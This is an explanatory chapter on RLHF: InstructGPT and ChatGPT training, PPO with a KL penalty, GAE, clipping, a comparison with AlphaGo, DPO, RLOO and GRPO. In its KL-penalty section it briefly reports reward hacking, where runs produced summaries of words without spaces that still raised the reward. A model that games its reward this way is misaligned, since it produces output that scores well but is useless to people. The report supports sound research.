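More examples don't help much if they are unlike what users ask for. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. Labellers preferred this model to the one trained on 12,725 prompts only 29.8% of the time. Most of the FLAN tasks were ones a computer can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

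OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. *LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", took this idea further by fine-tuning LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any RL. It reported "remarkable, competitive results" on a wide range of prompts.

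They explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a chatbot hardly needs a reward model. The idea is still popular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares the model to a student who learns more from a little good advice during office hours than from days with poor materials.

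The original paper gives a more cautious account, reporting that LIMA was less robust than commercial chatbots because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Good examples also took a lot of mental effort to write, which made the method hard to scale.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives stronger evidence against the hypothesis, which it calls "at best, an over-simplification". It tested Llama and Mistral models on standard benchmarks after fine-tuning them on growing numbers of examples. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, a handful of examples taught the models the right style, but many more examples made their answers considerably more accurate.

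These results are compatible because they come from different measures. LIMA looked at the general quality of answers, and a reader may like a clear, well-organised answer without noticing an arithmetic mistake. On a benchmark, that mistake lowers the score and the style has no effect. A thousand examples could therefore be plenty to train a chatbot to give pleasant answers, but far too few to make it good at mathematics.

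The dispute is also partly about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have used the word for three different things: training on few examples, changing few parameters, and using only a well-written prompt. The paper proposes instead to measure how long a program has to be to reach a given performance with the model's help. In its tests on two small open models, the versions after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) needed far shorter programs than the pretrained-only versions to reach the same strong performance. This fits OpenAI's word "unlocks" quite well, because the ability was already there after pretraining but was much harder to get at.

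This evidence doesn't settle whether RL is necessary. In InstructGPT's results, people noticed an improvement from RL beyond what training on 12,725 example prompts had achieved, but those examples were short and less carefully chosen than LIMA's. Developers have kept both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and before a newer kind of RL for tasks with checkable answers.

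### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described its training in two paragraphs of a blog post. OpenAI (2022) calls it a "sibling model" of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in how the company collected the data. ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then used PPO to train the chatbot on the resulting reward and repeated the process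 several times.

The post does not give the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, the size of either model, or how often the trainers agreed, and it does not compare ChatGPT before and after RL. Any such figures in accounts of ChatGPT's training are actually for InstructGPT. It is fairly safe to infer that ChatGPT's reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss, because OpenAI says the methods were the same as InstructGPT's.

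RL may not have improved ChatGPT by the same amount as InstructGPT, because ChatGPT started from a newer model and used different example conversations. OpenAI had already changed its procedure once before ChatGPT. In January 2022, it noted that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers used a slightly different training method from the one in the paper. The ChatGPT post now carries a notice that the product has "evolved substantially" since 2022, so the post describes only the first version.

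## How does reinforcement learning then change the chatbot?

In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is one answer, which ends when the model outputs a special end-of-text token.

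Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model writes three tokens: "It's", "Canberra" and the end marker. Each new state is the old text plus one more token. No opponent replies, so the model's own choices determine everything after the prompt. The reward model scores the complete answer, say at 2.0, and that score arrives with the last token. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount rate γ to 1, so the score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

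For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of the following cycle:

1. The model writes answers to 512 prompts, and the program records the probability of each token it chose.
2. The reward model scores the answers. The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before RL, calculates how probable it would have made the same tokens.
3. A value network estimates, at every token, how much reward is still to come. From these estimates the program works out an advantage for each token.
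4. Gradient steps adjust the policy and the value network, and the adjusted policy writes the next 512 answers.

That makes 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. In its RL stage, AlphaGo's policy played five times as many games as the chatbot wrote answers. Ouyang and colleagues call the set-up a bandit, which treats the whole answer as a single action, but PPO works on the answer token by token.

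### The KL penalty

The score is only part of the reward. For every token, the program also subtracts a *KL penalty*:

β ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability the current model gives the token, π_ref(a|s) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Suppose the current model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 after "It's", and the reference model gives it 0.50. The penalty is then 0.02 × ln 1.5, or about 0.008. If the other two tokens have the same probabilities in both models, the rewards for the three tokens are 0, −0.008 and 2.0.

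Even penalties as small as 0.008 add up over an answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and each is twice as probable as under the reference model, the total is 100 × 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4. That cancels a lead in score large enough for about 80% of labellers to prefer the answer. A token that has become less probable gets a small bonus instead. But the average of the logarithm over the answers the model writes can't be negative. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

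Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from putting all its probability on a single answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In earlier experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only its style, such as whether it was positive.

β is hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β could diverge from the original model by quite different amounts. In some experiments they therefore had the program adjust β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below.

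Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on summaries with open models and β = 0.05. Two of their runs with a model of about a billion parameters reached divergences of around 50 and 85. The penalty for a divergence of 85 is 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points, but the score rose by more than that, so the total reward still went up. The summaries from these runs had become strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose them over human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

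The penalty also failed to preserve some of GPT-3's abilities. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8 when the prompt included a few worked examples, but 52.0 after RL. Ouyang and colleagues increased β a hundredfold on a smaller model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. That model still lost some abilities, and its scores from the reward model fell.

Mixing in some pretraining worked better. For every answer in the RL stage, OpenAI also trained the model to predict the next tokens of eight pretraining texts. This brought the SQuAD score back to 69.9. It helped much less on DROP, another reading test, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 without worked examples and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Most of that drop came before RL, as the fine-tuned model had already fallen to 15.8. OpenAI's InstructGPT models include this extra pretraining, so their last stage was not purely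 RL.

### Which token deserves the credit?

The chatbot gets one score for a whole answer, just as AlphaGo gets one result for a whole game, so training has the same credit-assignment problem of working out how much each part contributed. REINFORCE with a single baseline would give "It's", "Canberra" and the end marker equal credit. PPO uses a value network, called the critic, to give them different amounts of credit.

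The reward model can't reliably predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, because OpenAI trained it only on complete answers. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs before the end marker were almost always negative and weren't meaningful. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score either, so it usually gets a fixed reward of −1. The reward model is still a good starting point for the value network, which begins as a copy of it and then learns to make this prediction. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network's weights separate from the policy's, because early updates to the value network could otherwise damage the policy's ability to write.

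Suppose the value network estimates 0.8 before the answer starts, because the model sometimes says "Sydney". The estimate is still 0.8 after "It's", which fits either city, and rises to 1.8 after "Canberra". With γ = 1, the TD errors are

"It's": 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

"Canberra": −0.008 + 1.8 − 0.8 ≈ 0.99

End marker: 2.0 + 0 − 1.8 = 0.2

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined such errors into an estimate of the advantage:

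Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is the TD error at token t and rₜ is the reward for that token. This is *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). The number λ, between 0 and 1, works much as it does in Sutton's TD(λ), except that TD(λ) estimates values and GAE estimates advantages. Other researchers had already published the formula in 1998 and 2009, as Schulman and colleagues acknowledge, but their analysis made it usable with more algorithms.

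For the three tokens, GAE gives these advantages:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| "Canberra" | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| End marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, the advantage is the TD error, as in a simple actor–critic program, and "Canberra" gets nearly all the credit. With λ = 1, the later value estimates cancel out, so a token's advantage is the actual reward from that token on minus the value estimate before it, as in REINFORCE with a learned baseline. "It's" then gets credit for a choice the model made afterwards. The end marker gets little credit for any λ, because the value network's estimate was already 1.8 by then.

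A low λ reduces the noise from such misplaced credit, but errors in the value network can then bias the policy's training, as in any actor–critic program. Schulman and colleagues consider such systematic errors worse than noise because more data doesn't remove them.

Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so the weight of a later TD error halves roughly every 14 tokens. A TD error at the end of a 100-token answer contributes 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, of its size to the first token's credit. The credit given to early tokens in long answers therefore depends heavily on the value network's accuracy.

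### The clipped objective

Once every token has an advantage, the program could take one ordinary policy-gradient step and discard the answers, but this would waste the large amount of computation used to generate them. But taking many steps on the same answers is risky because the policy-gradient rule assumes that the current policy generated them, and the policy changes with every step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that reusing data this way often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

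Their remedy, PPO, keeps track of the *probability ratio*:

ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.75 then and has 0.90 now, ρ is 1.2. PPO tries to maximise the average, over all tokens, of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearest end of the range otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the value used for InstructGPT, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. There are four ways for a token to be outside it:

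| Ratio ρ | Advantage Â | ρÂ | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Push upwards stops |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Push downwards continues |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Push upwards continues |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Push downwards stops |

In the first row, a good token is already 30% more probable than when the model wrote it. The objective is 2.4 for any ratio above 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing and the gradient is zero. In the second row, a bad token has become more probable, perhaps because it also appeared in good answers in the same batch. Lowering its probability raises the objective from −2.6, so the gradient keeps lowering it until the ratio falls to 0.8. If PPO used the clipped term alone, the objective would stay at −2.4 and the gradient would be zero, so it would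 not correct the mistake.

Updates for other tokens can still push a token's ratio past 1.2 despite clipping, because all tokens share the same weights. The range is also relative, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops the push, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Lambert warns that this can prevent a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument.

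The clip and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but they measure the change from different starting points. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the allowed range moves with each batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch can go from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 batches. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same reference model, so it limits how far the policy can drift over many batches.

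Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average score was −0.39, lowered by one task on which training made the robot much worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 raised the average to 0.82. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies gave an average of 0.74 at best.

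PPO also learned quickly on 49 Atari games. It won 30 of them when judged by average reward over the whole of training, while its closest rival, an algorithm called ACER, won 18. But ACER did better by the end of training, winning 28 games to PPO's 19 when judged by the last 100 episodes. PPO's main attractions were fast learning and simplicity.

The robot policies had only two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence for language models. Clipping may also have had less effect in InstructGPT's training. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight groups of 64 answers and used each group for one gradient step. The ratios were exactly 1 for the first group, and only the earlier steps could move them away from 1 for later groups. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, had gone through each batch four times.

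### A summary before and after

Huang and colleagues give an example of how such updates change a model's writing. In a Reddit post, a 22-year-old wrote that he had been with his girlfriend for five years and was desperate about his feelings for a friend. The fine-tuned model's one-sentence summary said that he had feelings for a friend and couldn't get them out of his head. After RL, a model of the same size also included the five-year relationship, his love for his girlfriend and his question about what to do. The reward model scored the first summary −3.4, the second 2.9 and the poster's own summary −1.7.

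The model found the style of the second summary by trying out summaries and getting higher scores for some than for others. No labeller had written that summary for it to copy. It is a single example, but it fits what Stiennon and colleagues found when labellers rated summaries on four qualities. Their RL-trained models did better on all four, and especially at covering the important information. The second summary isn't better in every way, though, since it ends abruptly with "Completely lost".

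### From REINFORCE to PPO

PPO still contains the update that Williams published. Every method in this line of descent multiplies ∇ln π(a|s), the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, by some factor:

| Method | Factor |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | r − b |
| Actor–critic | δₜ |
| Actor–critic with GAE | Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … |
| PPO | ρÂₜ, or 0 where clipping stops the push |

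For the first gradient step on a batch, ρ is 1, so PPO's factor is the advantage. That advantage is calculated using Sutton's TD error, and the value network is the same kind of critic that he and Barto used to balance a pole.

The limit on each update has a separate history. The objective ρÂ comes from *conservative policy iteration* (2002), a more cautious variant of Howard's policy iteration. In 2015, *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) combined this objective with a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. TRPO was reliable but complicated, and enforcing the limit took extra calculations. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as an approximation of TRPO's limit that avoids those calculations.

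### AlphaGo and InstructGPT side by side

The table compares how the three systems learned. For the 2016 AlphaGo, it describes the policy that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Policy that imitated human moves | Random weights | GPT-3, fine-tuned on human example answers |
| State | Board position | Board position, with the previous seven | Prompt and answer so far |
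| Action | A move | A move | The next token |
| Reward | +1 or −1 at the end, from the rules | +1 or −1 at the end, from the rules | Reward model's score at the end, minus a KL penalty for each token |
| Opponent | Earlier versions of itself | Itself | None |
| Value network | Separate; a baseline in the second training run, then part of the search | Second output of the same network; guides the search | Separate; used to calculate advantages |
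| Search | In matches, but not in the policy's training | In training and in matches | None |
| How the policy learns | REINFORCE | Imitates the search | PPO |
| Restraint on change | No penalty for leaving human play; varied opponents | New version had to win over 55% of test games | KL penalty, clipping and extra pretraining |

InstructGPT's training is more like that of the 2016 AlphaGo than that of AlphaGo Zero. Both InstructGPT and the 2016 AlphaGo first trained a policy to imitate people, then improved it with a policy-gradient method that used one result at the end of each episode. AlphaGo Zero did neither, and it learned from a search that has no counterpart in InstructGPT. Lambert lists a pretrained starting point among the differences between RLHF and standard RL, where the policy starts out random. InstructGPT differs from AlphaGo Zero in this way, but not from the 2016 AlphaGo.

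With the right settings, PPO becomes the REINFORCE update from AlphaGo's second training run, apart from details such as how a program scales the advantages. Setting β to 0 removes the KL penalty. Taking only one gradient step per batch keeps ρ at 1, so clipping never happens. Setting both γ and λ to 1 makes the advantage of each action equal to the final result minus the value network's estimate.

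The two systems may also have shared a problem. RL seems to have concentrated AlphaGo's policy on single moves, and the KL penalty is used partly to stop a language model from similarly concentrating on single answers.

DeepMind and OpenAI kept different parts of their systems after training. AlphaGo used its value network in matches, but not its RL policy. The finished InstructGPT model is the RL policy itself, and its value network is needed only during training.

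## How much of classical reinforcement learning does RLHF need?

Since InstructGPT, many developers have trained chatbots without a value network, and some have also dropped the reward model and the RL algorithm. Whether they lose anything by doing so depends on what kind of problem answering a prompt is.

### One action or many

PPO treats each token as an action, so writing an answer is an MDP. One can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that is rewarded immediately. The problem is then a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one action per situation and no later states. It resembles the slot machines in Sutton and Barto's experiment, except that the player sees a description of the situation before pulling a lever. It also has far more levers, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, more than the 10³⁶⁰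 possible games of Go.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes both views and points out that they are equivalent when the discount rate γ is 1. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL penalty for an answer equals the sum of the penalties for its tokens. In the example about Canberra, the token view has rewards of 0, −0.008 and 2.0, which add up to the bandit view's single reward of 1.992. Both views therefore have the same best policy. They differ on whether splitting the answer into tokens helps training.

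Much of what makes other RL problems sequential is missing when a chatbot writes a single answer. In backgammon, the dice and the opponent help determine the next position, whereas a chatbot's next state depends only on its own tokens, and it receives a single score at the end. Lambert adds that the answer doesn't affect the next prompt, because prompts come from a fixed dataset.

The only randomness is in which tokens the model samples. A value network can still learn from these choices, since the expected score rises when the model writes "Canberra" rather than "Sydney". But the model receives no outside information while it writes, so the task is close to the single-step problems where, according to Sutton, TD learning has no advantage over learning from the outcome.

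### The best policy under the KL penalty

In the bandit view the best policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, r(y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model. Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by e raised to the power r/β:

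π*(y) = π_ref(y) eʳ⁽ʸ⁾ᐟᵝ / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) eʳ⁽ʸ⁾ᐟᵝ over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Putting this in place of r(y) in the first formula cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the best policy, whatever the rewards are.

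Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.72 and 0.05 × 7.39, which add up to about 1.75. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the fourth column. The average reward is 0.35 under the reference model, 0.81 with β = 1 and 1.38 with β = 0.5. As β approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 1.

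With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, under this formula. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.65 per token, so β restrains the model more than the total suggests.

Developers can't calculate π* directly for a real chatbot, because Z is a sum over all those 10⁴⁷⁰ answers. PPO instead moves the policy towards π* by trial and error.

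The token view has a matching formula. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give it with the value of an action in place of the reward:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) e^(q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Here q*(s, a) is the expected return, penalties included, after choosing token a and continuing optimally. Suppose answer A starts with "It", while B and C start with "The". With β = 1, the value after "The" is the logarithm of the average of eʳ over the reference model's continuations, ln((0.25 × 2.72 + 0.05 × 7.39) / 0.30), or about 1.25. The value after "It" is 0. The formula gives "The" a weight of 0.30 × e¹·²⁵ ≈ 1.05 against 0.70 for "It", so its probability is 0.60, the total for B and C in the table (0.39 + 0.21). A model that writes the best answers one token at a time therefore needs token probabilities that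 reflect the values of unfinished answers, even if no separate network calculates those values.

The penalty also makes the problem easier to learn, at least in theory. In an ordinary bandit, a small error in the estimated rewards can switch the choice to a worse action, but with the penalty it only shifts the probabilities slightly, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove, for both bandits and MDPs, that the total loss from having to learn can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, rather than with √T as in earlier general results. As T goes from 10,000 to a million, √T grows tenfold, while ln T grows by only half.

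They suggest that this helps explain why chatbots improve after only tens of thousands of samples. However, the proof is for an algorithm that explores by deliberately overestimating uncertain rewards, which PPO doesn't do. It seems at least as likely that chatbots need so few samples because the pretrained model already writes good answers.

### Reinforcement learning or Bayesian updating?

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and then rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret RLHF this way, with the reference model as the prior and eʳᐟᵝ as the evidence. In the example with β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by 2.72.

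Korbak and colleagues argue that ordinary RL has the wrong aim for a language model. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the program explored every possible text. A language model should be able to write many good stories, not only the best one. The penalty prevents the model from collapsing to one answer. Other methods that move a model towards a target distribution, without maximising a reward, also work well and keep the variety. Korbak and colleagues therefore credit RLHF's success to the target distribution and doubt that RL is an adequate framework for it.

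The Bayesian reading is useful because it separates the choice of target from the way of reaching it. A chatbot can turn out badly because the reward was wrong or because training stopped far from π*, and these faults need different repairs. The Bayesian reading also shows that a program can sample from the target without any training. For the three answers, it could draw from the reference model and keep A 14% of the time, B 37% and C always. The answers it keeps have exactly the probabilities in the column for β = 1. It would discard about three out of four draws here, and far more with a small β and real answers, which is why training is still useful.

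But the equivalence comes from a more general theory called *control as inference*, which treats many kinds of decision-making as Bayesian updating. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to agents that act over many steps. If robots and game-playing agents can be described in the same way, the equivalence can't show that chatbots are a different sort of problem.

The theory also describes the end point of training, which actual runs may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings and doesn't yet explain why the reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

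### Training on the comparisons directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the formula for π* to remove both the reward model and the RL stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the rearranged version, in which the reward of an answer is β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Nobody can calculate Z, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels out. If a labeller preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

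loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)]

d = β ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l) / π_ref(l))

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. In the three-answer example, the best policy for β = 1 gives B a term of ln(0.39/0.25) ≈ 0.44 and A a term of ln(0.40/0.70) ≈ −0.56. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between their rewards. Anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can therefore calculate how the rewards differed, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

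At the start of training the two models are identical, so d is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Each gradient step makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. PPO can need four large networks in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network), while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. DPO also trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, as in supervised learning, so the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

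Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

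The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The only PPO model tested on this task was one that others had released, and it did not beat the original model, which had no preference training. The DPO paper instead compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO that generated 128 answers and kept the one with the highest reward score. DPO did about as well or better. The failure of the PPO model to improve on the original is stronger evidence that PPO is hard to set up than that it is limited. PPO may also have done worse than it can on summarization, since Huang and colleagues later got a similar-sized model to nearly 80% on the same task, though with a different judge.

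### Dropping the value network

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept the RL but removed most of what PPO adds to REINFORCE. They argue that PPO was designed for policies that start out random, such as a robot's, where updates are noisy and a big one can ruin the policy. In their view, chatbots don't have this problem because a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens.

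Experiments tested this by varying parts of PPO. Setting λ = 1, which uses the actual reward and treats the value network only as a baseline, produced a higher reward than any lower λ tested. The value network's errors evidently hurt training more than its noise reduction helped. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it.

Their preferred method, *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), treats the whole answer as one action. The model writes k answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The baseline for the last is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so its advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. The other advantages are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Each baseline excludes the answer's own reward, so it doesn't depend on the action, and Williams's proof still applies.

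The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the reference text, which was a human-written summary or the preferred answer from a dialogue dataset. Pythia and Llama are open language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE on whole answers, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
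| REINFORCE on tokens, learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The two REINFORCE rows come closest to a direct test of the bandit view against the token view. Splitting the answer into tokens and training a network to supply baselines did not improve results, and on the Llama model the results were slightly worse.

PPO's 32.0% on that model is harder to trust. Its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so this run had probably gone wrong. The 10-point gap on summaries is better evidence for RLOO, although RLOO learned from more answers per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues also used GPT-4's judgements throughout and didn't check them against human judgements.

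*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) removes the value network too but keeps PPO's clipping. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for a model that solves mathematics problems, and it later became a standard method for training reasoning models. The case for it is largely about cost. A value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that paper, and calculates

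Â = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in an answer gets this same advantage. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. These are RLOO's advantages divided by about 2.5, so within one prompt the two methods weight the answers in the same proportions.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each prompt changes the model. Rewards of 2.90, 2.95, 3.00 and 3.15 would produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, so a prompt whose answers get nearly equal rewards has as much influence as one whose rewards differ widely. With a learned reward model, such small differences may be mostly noise. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are. It also describes a bias in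 GRPO that can favour longer answers. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's update by its length, so each token in a long bad answer is discouraged less than a token in a short one. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects this bias.

DeepSeek also used GRPO outside mathematics, in the general training of a chatbot, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) tested the idea more broadly by replacing PPO's value network with a group baseline. The resulting method matched or exceeded PPO on a range of standard benchmarks.

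### Does trial and error still help?

RLOO and GRPO show that preference training can do without a value network. DPO makes the stronger claim that it can also do without trial and error. The methods differ as follows:

| | Reward model | Value network | Model writes answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| RLOO and GRPO | yes | no | yes |
| DPO | no | no | no |

Most later comparisons have been unfavorable to DPO on this point. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by academic, industrial and open-source groups in which online methods, where the model learns from its own new answers, beat offline ones such as DPO. One of these studies compared PPO directly with DPO.

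They found this puzzling. They proved that RLHF and DPO must arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training is perfect. Training a reward model first can only lose information from the human comparisons, and the model's own answers add no new human judgements.

Both sides of the experiment used DPO's loss, to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline version trained on human comparisons of summaries. The online version first trained a reward model on those same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO's loss. With the same starting model and the same number of gradient steps, the online version won clearly, with GPT-4o as judge. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without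 new human data.

Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the online gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make good weights easier to find. The gain also remained when all the training summaries came from a single model, so it doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data. Reward models that score a whole answer did predict new preferences better than those built from token probabilities, such as DPO's hidden reward model. They were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

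Their own explanation is that judging is easier than writing. A fairly simple rule may be enough to tell a good summary from a bad one, while a policy that writes good summaries is much more complicated. RLHF first learns the simple rule by training a reward model, then searches only for policies that score well under it. DPO has to learn the complicated policy directly from the comparisons. They support this by reporting that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy. They claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it, and they tested it mainly on summaries.

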